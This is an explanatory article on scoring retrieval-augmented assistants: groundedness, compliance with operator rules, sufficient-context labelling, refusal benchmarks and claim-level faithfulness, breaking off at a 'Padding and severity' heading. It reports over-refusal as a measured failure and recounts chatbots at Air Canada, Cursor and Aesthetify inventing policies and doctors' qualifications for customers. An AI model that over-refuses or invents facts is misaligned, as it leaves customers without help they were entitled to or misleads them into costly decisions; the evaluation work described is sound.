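# Scoring a language model's answers against retrieved context: unsupported claims, broken instructions, refusals and escalation

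## What is scored: an answer, the passages behind it and the instructions over it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers using documents fetched for each question as well as what it learned in training. Companies use RAG assistants for customer support and for questions about internal manuals, where the right answer is often in a document that the model has never seen or that has changed since its training. Scoring such an assistant means judging each answer against the passages the model was given and the standing instructions of the organisation that runs the assistant (the operator).

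### From question to answer

When a customer types a question, a search system compares it with a collection of documents, which the operator has usually cut into short passages, and returns the few passages that match best. These passages are the context. The context is much smaller than the collection, which matters for scoring because the right document may exist but not reach the model. The software then gives the model the question, the context and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on things like permitted topics, format and when to call a human.

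The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) express the probability of the next token as p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x, r), where x is the question, r the retrieved passages and y₍<t₎ the answer so far. The passages change the probabilities but do not limit the answer to what the passages contain. What the model learned in training also affects every token, so a sentence with no basis in the passages can come right after one copied from them.

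### A broadband company's assistant

Take an invented British broadband company whose assistant answers from a set of help articles. One of them reads:

> **Cancelling your broadband.** Customers may cancel within 14 days. A fee may apply if equipment is not returned.

The system prompt contains five rules:

1. Answer only from the articles.
2. Name the article.
3. Stay under 80 words.
4. Promise no refunds.
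5. If the articles do not cover the question, say so and offer a human.

The article answers the first question below. No article touches on the second.

| Question | Good reply | Bad reply |
|---|---|---|
| Can I cancel after ten days, and will I be charged? | Yes. According to "Cancelling your broadband", you may cancel within 14 days, so ten days is in time. A fee may apply if you do not return the equipment. | Yes, you can cancel free of charge and we will refund your first month. Just send the router back, or we will charge you £50. |
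| Can I take my router to Spain? | Our articles do not cover using the router abroad, so I cannot tell you. Would you like me to pass you to a member of our team? | Yes. Your router will work anywhere in Spain. Plug it into the phone socket and it will connect as it does at home. |

For the cancellation question the model has sufficient context, meaning enough to answer from. The bad reply is right that ten days is in time, but it then makes several unsupported claims. A claim is one statement that a reader can check as supported or unsupported. The article does not make cancellation free, and it does not mention a refund or £50. The reply also turns a fee that "may" apply into one that will. These are all unsupported additions, which include invented facts, true facts from outside the context, and wording that makes the source sound firmer than it is. The reply also breaks two rules, because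 it names no article and promises a refund.

The router question is out of scope. A question is out of scope when the supplied context is not enough to answer it or when the system prompt excludes its topic. The good reply is a refusal, which here means declining for lack of evidence. Many papers call this abstention. Declining because a request is dangerous is a safety refusal, which is a separate matter. The offer at the end of the good reply can lead to escalation, which means passing the conversation or the decision to a human. The bad reply is a missed refusal, because the model answered although the context was insufficient. The opposite error is over-refusal, which the assistant would commit if it told the first customer that the articles do not cover cancellation.

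### Why one reference answer is not enough

The oldest way to score a written answer is to compare it with a reference answer prepared in advance. This works for a date or a postcode but can fail badly for prose, because the same meaning can be worded in many ways. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris serves as France's capital", which an exact match would treat as different answers. Automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE relax the comparison by counting shared words and phrases, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers all three of limited use for RAG, because there is often no single correct answer.

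The cancellation question shows that counting shared words can score an unsupported answer above a fair paraphrase. Suppose the reference answer is "You can cancel within 14 days. A fee may apply if you do not return the equipment." An assistant that changes "may" to "will" shares 16 of its 17 words (94%) with the reference, but tells the customer something the article does not support. Another assistant gives a fair paraphrase, "Yes, ten days is inside the cancellation period, though keeping our equipment could cost you," but only 4 of its 15 words (27%) appear in the reference.

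The second problem is that groundedness depends on what the search returned, while the reference answer is fixed for each question. A better measure of similarity would not fix this. If the search misses the cancellation article, the model should refuse to answer, but a scorer who has only the reference will mark that refusal wrong. The same scorer will give full marks to a model that guessed "14 days" from general knowledge of consumer law. For this reason, *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends judging retrieval and answer separately, for instance by first measuring what share of the relevant documents the search found. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, scores a system against the passages the system retrieved if the record of the run includes them, and otherwise against the test set's own passages.

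A reference answer also doesn't usually include the operator's rules. A reply can match every fact in it and still break those rules by running to 200 words or leaving out the name of the article.

### True, grounded and compliant

An answer is true if its claims match the facts. Its groundedness is the degree to which the context supports its claims, whether or not they are true. Many papers call this faithfulness. An answer is compliant if it follows the system prompt. A good answer has all three properties, and it is easy to mistake one for proof of another.

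The broadband assistant's first rule, "answer only from the articles", makes groundedness an instruction, so any ungrounded answer also breaks that rule. To keep the three properties separate, the scorer can leave rule 1 to the groundedness check and judge compliance on the other four rules. For the second row of the table below, suppose also that the company has just extended its cancellation period to 30 days and nobody has updated the article.

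| Reply | True | Grounded | Compliant with rules 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (On Spain) British and Spanish mains both supply 230 volts, so the router will power up with a plug adapter. | Yes | No: no article covers it | No: rule 5 called for a refusal and the offer of a human |
| (On cancelling) The cancellation period is 14 days. | No: it is now 30 | Yes | No: it names no article |
| (On cancelling) According to "Cancelling your broadband", you may cancel within 60 days. | No | No | Yes |

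The last reply may be the most dangerous of the three, because the citation makes the invention look checked.

A grounded falsehood, like the one in the second row, is a fault in the documents, so comparing the answer with the context will not reveal it. *AuditKIT* treats this as a practical problem in banking and other regulated settings, where a grounded answer can rest on a source that is stale, unauthorised or wrongly attributed. It proposes checks that need no language model, such as whether the documents were current on the date of the decision and whether the search stayed within the user's access rights. A grounded claim can also fail to answer the question. Fadeeva and colleagues point to answers in which the model picks the wrong name from a passage that mentions it.

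Researchers disagree over what to do with a claim that is true but has no support in the context, such as the one about Spanish mains voltage. Some count every unsupported claim as a hallucination, the field's loose term for plausible invention. Fadeeva and colleagues object that this mislabels correct statements, and argue that for fact-checking the false claims matter more than the ungrounded ones. They connect the two properties with the law of total probability. For a claim c:

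P(c is true) = P(c is grounded) × P(c is true | grounded) + P(c is not grounded) × P(c is true | not grounded)

Groundedness is good evidence that a claim is true only when the documents are accurate. Suppose a claim has a 0.9 probability of being grounded, claims from the model's memory are true half the time, and grounded claims are true 98% of the time because the company maintains its articles. The claim is then true with probability 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932. If the company neglects its articles and only 60% of grounded claims are true, the probability drops to 0.59.

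The objection is strongest for questions of general knowledge, where a reader can look the fact up elsewhere. For a company's cancellation terms, the articles are often the only authority the scorer can consult, and an operator who lets the model answer from memory can't tell which of its guesses are right. Truth is also harder to establish than groundedness. *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, checks both with nearly the same procedure, but it uses the retrieved passages for groundedness and searches a wider knowledge base for truth. The wider search is the main source of difficulty. When Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o label claims with the help of web search, its "true" labels were right about 90% of the time, but its "false" and "unverifiable" labels only about 40%. Human review of the doubtful labels raised overall accuracy from 78% to 91% on answers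 by Llama 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta. These figures are from 2025, and the models have since been superseded. Still, a support team that scores thousands of replies has reason to begin with groundedness, count true but unsupported claims as unsupported additions, and audit the articles separately.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

When there is no single answer to match, a scorer needs a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points or verdicts attached to each. Commey describes how a vague wish for a support chatbot, such as "accurate", becomes several specific criteria: the retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the system declines when the sources fall short. Some rubrics also contain a gate, a condition that sets the whole score to zero when it fails. Code can check a few criteria, such as the 80-word limit. Others require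 reading, and for these many teams use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to apply the rubric to another model's answer. To score the broadband assistant, the judge needs the question, the system prompt, the answer and the same context the assistant had. It typically splits the answer into claims and checks each against the passages.

The main attraction of LLM judging is its low cost. Commey puts it at $10 to $50 per thousand answers, compared with $1,000 or more for human rating. LLM judges' scores correlate with human ratings at roughly 0.70 to 0.85, compared with 0.40 to 0.60 for BERTScore. These ranges are approximate, come from earlier work and vary a good deal with the task, so a judge's verdicts need checking too.

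When scoring takes little time and money, it is practical to re-run the whole test after every change of wording, and Commey's experiment gives a reason to do so. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took a 30-case test of whether answers from retrieved documents carried the required citations and content. It passed 26 cases at first, but only 9 after Commey appended a set of generic rules to the user's prompt. The test is small and the model is old, but few people reading the rules would have guessed that they would lower the score.

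### Chatbots that invented facts about their operators

Three public cases show the harm unsupported answers can cause. In the first, in November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out requests after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the case is not evidence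 about language models or RAG. But a groundedness check would catch this kind of error if the linked page were in the context.

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, were logged out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported for Fortune that users who wrote to support were told by "Sam", a bot, that this was expected under a new login policy, which did not exist. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Reports of cancelled subscriptions followed, and the co-founder Michael Truell apologised publicly. The logouts appear to have come from a software fault on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*; the company refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI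 replies to support emails. Goldman does not report whether the bot worked from retrieved documents. Either way, it would have served the customer better by admitting that it had no explanation and passing the case to an engineer, who might have found the fault sooner.

The third case comes closest to the broadband example. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a German cosmetic-treatment company, whether its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot said yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two follow-up questions, it gave them two more specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The doctors held none of the three. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour on 12 May 2026 in a judgment the association has published. Aesthetify told the court that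 the bot drew only on the company's own web texts and FAQs, stored in a vector database (a common search component of RAG systems). The association did not concede this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false statement about the doctors' qualifications, so the bot's answers went beyond them.

After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had the bot reprogrammed with an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court took the ease of this change as proof that the company controlled what its chatbot told customers. But the filter would also block true, grounded answers about other doctors with specialist titles whom the website had at some point advertised, some of whom had since left the company.

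The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the case was still on appeal in June 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The judges reasoned that people considering cosmetic surgery would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications, so a careful operator would have foreseen the question before launch and made sure that the chatbot did not answer it falsely. They left open whether the same holds when a customer provokes a false answer with a leading question.

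## Deciding what response each question calls for

Someone has to label each test question beforehand with the response it calls for, because a judge cannot tell from the reply alone whether a refusal is correct. For example, "Our articles do not cover that" is the right reply when the broadband customer asks about using a router in Spain, but not when the customer asks about cancelling. The basic labels are "answer" and "refuse". Some test sets also have labels for other responses, such as asking the customer what they mean or correcting a mistaken assumption in the question.

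### Context, collection or world

Whether a question is answerable depends on the body of information it is judged against. Test sets use the context, the whole collection, or the world at large. These often give the same label, but the labels can differ when the search fails. In the earlier case where the search misses the cancellation article, the model might reply that the articles do not cover the question.

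| Yardstick | Label | Verdict on the refusal | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Refuse | Correct | With the search, which needs its own score |
| Collection | Answer | Wrong | With the system as a whole; the verdict does not separate search from model |
| World | Answer | Wrong | With the system as a whole, even if the collection had lacked the article |

Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X. A system that searches only once may find documents that mention the server's ID, but it will not look up that ID in a second database, where the specifications are. The reply "not found" is then correct if judged against the retrieved context, but a failure if judged against the whole collection.

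The choice depends on what the score is for. A developer comparing two language models should base the expected response on the retrieved context, because otherwise a model loses points for not using passages it never received. An operator deciding whether the assistant is ready for customers also needs to know how often it fails on questions the collection covers.

Judging whether a question is answerable by what anyone could find out suits assistants that can search widely. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) treats a question as unanswerable if it asks about something nobody knows, rests on a false premise or leaves out information needed to answer it. By this standard, the router question would be labelled "answer", since anyone can find out whether a British router works in Spain. But the company's first rule requires the assistant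 to answer only from the articles.

### What makes a context sufficient

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define the context yardstick precisely, starting from the observation that a relevant passage may still not answer the question. Two members of the team, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), illustrate this in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* with a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its code. A passage on what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant but insufficient because it doesn't name the laboratory, while a passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

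The definition takes a question Q and a context C:

A question has sufficient context if and only if it has a plausible answer given the information in the retrieved context.

A′ is "plausible" if it is the right kind of thing, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The labeller does not have to know the correct answer. This is the main difference from an entailment check, which tests whether the context supports an answer supplied in advance.

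Joren and colleagues also address harder cases. The model may have to combine several facts, but the context must contain the links between them. The birthplace of Bob's mother does not establish where Bob was born unless the context adds, for example, that all her children were born in New York. If a question is ambiguous, the context is sufficient when it distinguishes the possible meanings and answers each one, for instance by giving the sport of each of two people called Mia. If a passage is ambiguous, the context must also contain something that resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but a mention of Ali's train to Marseille does. Contradictory or inconclusive information makes the context insufficient.

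Nobody checks A′ against the facts, so a sufficient context can contain a wrong answer. The broadband company's out-of-date article is sufficient for the question about cancelling, so the right label is "answer". *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), a study of small models, uses the opposite label in one of its four test conditions, where the researchers replace the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and expect the model to refuse. A model that sees only the altered passage can refuse only if it already knows enough to doubt the passage, so the label partly tests memory. The label would be unfair for a company assistant, because the model has no independent knowledge of the company's terms.

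In *EviBench* (2026), a test of questions about products, the expected response when a document is missing is still an answer if the remaining evidence is enough. A conflict between sources calls for a refusal only if it concerns the fact the question asks about and nothing in the evidence resolves it. Joren and colleagues' labels are also binary, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) notes, so they do not fit questions that the context only partly covers.

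### An automatic rater

Labelling by hand is slow, so Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, do it. Their prompt contains the passages, the question and the date it was asked, since some answers change over time. They instruct the model to list the smaller questions it needs to settle to reach a verdict, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, and to answer them one at a time. The model then writes an explanation, followed by 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. For the cancellation question, it would need to establish that the article gives a period of 14 days, that ten is less than 14, and that the article says when a fee may apply, which makes the label 1.

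The researchers tested the rater on 115 pairs of questions and contexts that they had labelled by hand. They made the set difficult by including passages that mention the names in the question without answering it. The rater matched the human label 93.0% of the time when its prompt included one worked example and 87.0% without it. A much simpler method, which checks whether the correct answer appears in the context, reached 80.9%, but it needs that answer in advance. With only 115 pairs, the rater's true accuracy on similar material could plausibly be from about 87% to 96% with the worked example. A company's own manuals may be easier or harder to rate, so it is worth labelling a sample of them by hand.

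MuSiQue, a standard test set whose questions require several facts, supplies its own passages. Even so, the rater judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of sampled questions from the part labeled "answerable". A team that relied on that label could have marked proper refusals as errors on more than half of the questions.

### What models do when the context is insufficient

Of the 115 hand-labelled pairs, 52 had insufficient context. The five models, all from 2024, responded to them as follows.

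| Model | Wrong answer | Refusal | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |

On the larger public test sets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient context. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In other cases, the model filled a gap with what it had learned in training, or the rater made a mistake. Joren and colleagues count these answers as correct because their ideal system may combine the context with the model's own knowledge. Under the broadband company's first rule, the same answers would be missed refusals. The labels therefore need to specify whether an answer from memory counts as correct.

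Models also refused less often when given retrieved passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% without retrieval to 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is expected, since many of the passages did answer the question. More worryingly, Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% when the context was insufficient. They suspect that any context at all makes a model more confident.

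Results for newer models are mixed. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 correctly refused every question whose passages contradicted each other, while many other models relied on one source without cross-checking it. Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised the average share of answerable questions they got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they handled correctly from 54.7% to 47.7%.

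### Six kinds of unanswerable request

A label of "insufficient" does not specify what the assistant should do instead of answering. The UAEval4RAG framework, from Salesforce's *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024), divides unanswerable requests into six kinds and lists the acceptable replies to each.

| Kind | Example | Acceptable replies |
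|---|---|---|
| Underspecified: lacks essential information | "Is a pet allowed?" | Refuse, ask for clarification, or cover several readings |
| False presupposition | The opening date of the first Disney resort in Georgia, which has none | Refuse, or challenge the premise and perhaps answer a corrected question |
| Nonsensical | "How do I turn purple into time?" | Refuse, ask for clarification, or point out that the request makes no sense |
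| Modality-limited: needs an unsupported format | A photo, from a text-only system | State that the system does not support the format |
| Safety-concerned | How to disable the seat-belt chime in other people's cars | Give a safety refusal, or explain the danger |
| Out-of-database: relevant to the collection but not answered in it | A guide to opening an account with an online tool, when the documents only describe the tool | Refuse, or explain that the collection lacks the information |

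The criteria are inconsistent on whether a model may simply refuse an underspecified request. The published definitions allow a plain refusal, but the prompt for the LLM judge labels "I don't know" an unacceptable answer to "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?" because the model should have asked which country. The stricter version is better for customer support, where a short clarifying question may be all the customer needs.

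Whether a request is underspecified can also depend on the document collection. "Is a pet allowed?" is a clear question to a single hotel's assistant, but the prompt that checks for underspecified requests does not include the documents. An operator should remove questions like this from the test by hand.

Underspecified requests were the hardest kind in the study. When the passages came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 17% of GPT-4o's replies to such requests were acceptable, compared with 30% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 34% of Gemini Pro's. These requests are still difficult for models in 2026. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can recognise an ambiguous question when prompted to, but often answer it instead of asking for clarification, and that retrieved context widens this gap between recognition and behaviour. Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026), in *MTRAG-UN*,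 find that underspecified and unanswerable questions remain a problem in longer conversations.

### Making test questions from a collection

UAEval4RAG can produce these requests from any set of documents. For the first five kinds, the software picks a random passage and gives it to a language model with the definition of the kind and some examples. The model writes a request and explains why it fits. The software then uses a second prompt to check the request against the definition, and discards it if it fails.

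Out-of-database requests require a fact that is close to the collection's subject but missing from the collection. The software extracts key phrases from the documents, uses them to find recent news articles, and has a model write a question and answer from each article. It then retrieves the six passages in the collection most similar to the question and has a model try to answer from them. If that answer does not match the one from the news article, the question counts as out-of-database.

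This last check is weaker than its name suggests because it covers only six passages, and the answer could be in another one. An assistant with a better search might find that passage, answer correctly and lose marks. If the collection has only a few hundred help articles, a person could search all of it for each question and remove the mislabelled questions.

Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for TriviaQA and 100 for MuSiQue. They judged that 92% of the requests in each set fitted their category, with agreement between reviewers of 0.85 and 0.88 respectively. This is stronger evidence that the requests fit their categories than that the collection lacks the answers, because the reviewers saw the requests and explanations but did not search the documents.

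### Acceptable replies and the joint score

An LLM judge labels each reply as answering the request, asking for clarification or leaving the request unanswered. The shares of replies with these labels are the answered, ask-for-clarification and unanswered ratios. The judge also decides whether each reply was acceptable for that kind of request, and the share judged acceptable is the acceptable ratio.

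Whether a reply answers the question and whether it is acceptable are separate verdicts. If a user asks "Is a pet allowed?" and the system explains that it depends on the place, giving one campsite as an example, the reply counts as answered and acceptable. If a user asks to hear a recording of the storming of the Bastille and the system says it could not find one, the reply counts as unanswered and unacceptable, because a text-only system should have explained that it cannot play audio. The researchers labelled 150 replies themselves, and three judge models matched their acceptability labels on 81% to 84% of the replies.

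A system that refuses everything would do well on unanswerable requests, so Peng and colleagues combine the acceptable ratio with correctness on answerable questions:

joint score = 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio

These are the weights used in the paper's experiments, and users can set others. One experiment tested GPT-4o with three prompts for answering from retrieved passages. These are the results on MuSiQue, with the joint score calculated from the formula.

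| Prompt | Answerable questions it answered | Correct | Acceptable ratio | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.6% | 49.0% | 61.7% | 52.8 |
| Describes the kinds of unanswerable request and how to respond | 59.0% | 44.0% | 85.8% | 56.5 |
| Use only the context, otherwise refuse | 25.0% | 16.0% | 88.0% | 37.6 |

(The paper prints 62.78 and 86.54 for the first two joint scores, which do not follow from its own figures.)

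The third prompt, which resembles the broadband company's first rule, greatly lowers the correctness score. Peng and colleagues measure correctness against MuSiQue's reference answers, whatever the search returned. A refusal therefore counted as an error even when the search had missed the necessary passages and refusing was right given the context. Running a sufficient-context rater on the same passages would show how much of the loss was over-refusal.

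### Why off-topic questions are too easy

The simplest way to test refusals is to ask about something unrelated to the documents. If someone asks the broadband assistant for a pancake recipe, the search returns nothing useful and little that could mislead the model. Asking whether engineers visit on Sundays is a harder test when the context describes engineer visits but doesn't give the days. Peng and colleagues make a similar point about safety, noting that a Disney chatbot may reject a request for help with a financial crime only because its documents don't cover the subject.

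Their out-of-database questions stay close to the collection, but the models still found them fairly easy. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o's replies to them were acceptable 85% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 97%. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, object that such questions mostly ask for simple facts, some of which the model may know from training. They propose harder ones, called CRUMQs, which require a model to combine several passages. The process has five steps:

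1. A language model extracts topics from the collection and from the requests that users have made of it.
2. The software looks for recent articles on each topic in the news and in scientific databases, preferably on events after the models' training ended.
3. It cuts the articles and the collection's own documents into passages, and forms groups of two to six with at least one outside passage in each. A model writes questions that draw on several passages in the group. If all the passages come from outside, the question is fully unanswerable from the collection. If some come from the collection, it is partly unanswerable.
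4. The software retrieves the ten most relevant passages from the collection, and a judge checks that they do not answer the question.
5. A model writes out the reasoning with all the documents available, and the software drops questions that take the wrong number of steps. Another check removes questions that don't need their passages or have more than one answer.

The fifth step exists because many questions that seem to require several steps have a shortcut. Suppose a customer asks when the maker of their router was founded. The model is meant to identify the maker, then find its founding date. But if only one date appears in the context, the model can give that date without working out who made the router. To measure this, Liu and colleagues used an existing probe that estimates how much of its score a model could achieve without connecting the passages. The estimate was up to 96.7% for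 MultiHop-RAG, an earlier test set, and at most 23.6% for CRUMQs.

The new questions were also harder to handle properly. Three systems using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave acceptable replies to 23–28% of CRUMQs, compared with 28–67% of UAEval4RAG questions about the same two collections. They correctly answered 12–19% of CRUMQs, although the collection was not supposed to contain the answers. Evidently, some answerable questions passed the checks, or the models could answer them without the collection. The fourth step has the same weakness as the check in UAEval4RAG, although it uses ten passages instead of six.

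Answerable questions need as much care as unanswerable ones. If the answerable questions are all short and the unanswerable ones long, a model can score well by using length to decide which to answer. Xie and colleagues therefore paired answerable questions with similar unanswerable ones. They matched "How many eggs do tigers lay?", which has a false premise, with an answerable question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. A broadband company could pair "Can I take my router to Spain?" with a question about taking it to a new address, if an article answers the second question.

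### How the mix of questions changes the winner

Even with perfect labels, the share of unanswerable questions can decide which system comes first. Suppose system X answers 90% of answerable questions correctly but refuses only 40% of unanswerable ones, while system Y scores 75% and 90%. If u is the unanswerable share, the overall scores are:

X = 0.90 × (1 − u) + 0.40 × u = 0.90 − 0.50u

Y = 0.75 × (1 − u) + 0.90 × u = 0.75 + 0.15u

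When 10% of the questions are unanswerable, X leads by 0.85 to 0.765, but at 50%, Y leads by 0.825 to 0.65. They tie when 0.15 = 0.65u, where u is the unanswerable share, which is about 23%. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of questions, even though the systems stay the same. The weights in UAEval4RAG's joint score are equivalent to a test with 30% unanswerable questions, so they would put Y ahead by 0.795 to 0.75.

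Whether search improves a model's overall score can depend on how many of the questions are unanswerable. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Hermes3-3B, a small open model, answered 35.0% of answerable questions correctly without search and 54.2% with it, but its correct handling of unanswerable questions fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Search therefore improves its overall score only if fewer than about 37% of the questions are unanswerable. For the nine models' average scores, the threshold is about 66%. Half the questions in the test set are unanswerable, which is convenient for research but probably far from the share most support teams see.

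An operator can estimate the share of unanswerable questions by labelling a random sample of real ones, but the result depends on the yardstick. Suppose the broadband company's articles cover 900 of every 1,000 questions, and the search misses the right article for 20% of those. Then 100 questions are unanswerable by the collection yardstick and 280 by the context yardstick. At that second share, 28%, Y is the better system. If the company improves the search to miss only 5%, the context yardstick gives 145 questions, or 14.5%, and X is better. The company would need to re-estimate the mix whenever it changes the search, and it should report the two rates separately so that anyone can recalculate the total.

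## Finding unsupported additions claim by claim

When "answer" is the right label for a question, the scorer must still check whether the context supports the reply. A single verdict on the whole reply is hard to act on because even one sentence can contain both a copied fact and an invented one, so judges usually check each claim separately.

### Splitting and checking an answer

Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the makers of an open-source monitoring tool, describes three steps. An LLM judge lists the claims in the answer and decides whether the context supports each one, and ordinary code then works out the score. Suppose the broadband customer asks again about cancelling after ten days, and the assistant replies:

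> Hello! According to "Cancelling your broadband", you may cancel within 14 days, so ten days is in time. A fee may apply if you do not return the equipment. The fee is £50. Can I help with anything else?

The greeting and the offer of help need no support, so the judge drops them. Langfuse also leaves out hedges, questions to the user and admissions such as "I could not find this in the documentation", because counting these as unsupported claims would penalize honest refusals. The compliance check covers the naming of the article, which leaves four claims to check here.

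| Claim | What the article contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| You may cancel within 14 days | The same statement | Supported |
| Ten days is in time | The 14-day limit, from which this follows | Supported |
| A fee may apply if you do not return the equipment | The same statement | Supported |
| The fee is £50 | No amount | Unsupported |

If the assistant had given the cancellation period as 30 days, the label would be "contradicted". Many scorers merge this label with "unsupported" because the claim fails either way, but the distinction helps whoever fixes the assistant. When a claim is contradicted, the model was given the right fact and misstated it. An unsupported claim often fills a gap in the retrieved text, so the first thing to check is whether the search missed an article that gives the amount.

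The judge's instructions need to define support. In Langfuse's prompt, a claim is supported only if the context states or directly implies it. Paraphrase is acceptable, but outside knowledge does not count. Langfuse advises spelling this out because judges otherwise tend to mark true statements as supported even when the context doesn't support them. It also advises against letting the judge do the arithmetic.

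### The faithfulness formula

The standard score is the share of claims that the context supports:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The reply above scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The bad reply from the first section contains five claims: the customer can cancel after ten days, cancelling is free, the company will refund the first month, it will charge for an unreturned router, and the charge is £50. The article supports only the first, so the score is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2.

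The formula became popular through RAGAS, an open-source evaluation library that Shahul Es and three colleagues described in a 2024 paper. Sewon Min and colleagues had already split text into small facts in 2023 for FActScore, a measure of factual precision in long texts. The RAGAS version needs no reference answer, so it can score real customer conversations as well as prepared tests, provided that the software keeps the context for each reply.

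Later versions differ mainly in how they treat claims that are partly right. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) labels each claim as supported, partially hallucinated or fully hallucinated, and counts both kinds of hallucinated claim as failures. It accepts paraphrase, but names, places, organisations and dates must match the context exactly, because models often swap one name for another or get a date wrong. A broadband company would want prices to match exactly too.

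On 100 test answers, some of them deliberately partial, off-topic or hallucinated, this strict score averaged 0.40 and RAGAS averaged 0.52. Two tools can therefore give quite different "faithfulness" figures for the same answers, though the lower average does not by itself mean that the strict score is more accurate.

The formula is undefined for a reply with no claims, such as a bare "I don't know". Langfuse's code gives such replies 1.0, whether or not the refusal was right.

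### Share, count or pass/fail

A scorer can turn the labels into a penalty in three common ways: use the share of claims that are supported, count the unsupported claims, or fail any answer that contains an unsupported claim. The table compares these methods on three answers.

| Answer | Share supported | Unsupported count | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 claims, 1 invented | 0.95 | 1 | Fail |
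| 2 claims, 1 invented | 0.50 | 1 | Fail |
| 20 claims, 5 invented | 0.75 | 5 | Fail |

By share, the first answer is nearly perfect and the second is half wrong, although each contains one invention. If the invention is a £50 fee, a customer who relies on it is no better off for having also read 19 correct statements. The count and pass/fail give both answers the same result. A worse problem with the share is that it ranks the third answer above the second, even though the third contains five times as many inventions.

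*Groundedness judge & scorer*, the documentation for a tool from the data company Databricks, gives an example of pass/fail scoring. The question is "What is the capital of France?" and the context contains only the statement that Paris is the capital. The answer "Paris, which has a population of 10 million people" gets a "no" because nothing in the context supports the population figure. Scoring by the share of supported claims would give the answer 0.5, because the context supports one of its two claims.

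Pass/fail scoring penalizes long answers, even when each claim is equally reliable. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, an answer with five claims fails with probability 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, and one with 20 claims fails with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The average share of supported claims is 0.98 in both cases. The same calculation applies to a judge that wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, so a fully supported answer with 20 claims would fail about a third of the time.

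For a support assistant, the count of unsupported claims probably comes closest to measuring the harm, since a customer may act on each one. Pass/fail suits deciding whether a reply can go out unchanged. The share is more useful for tracking a system over time, as long as answers stay about the same length.

### Padding and severity

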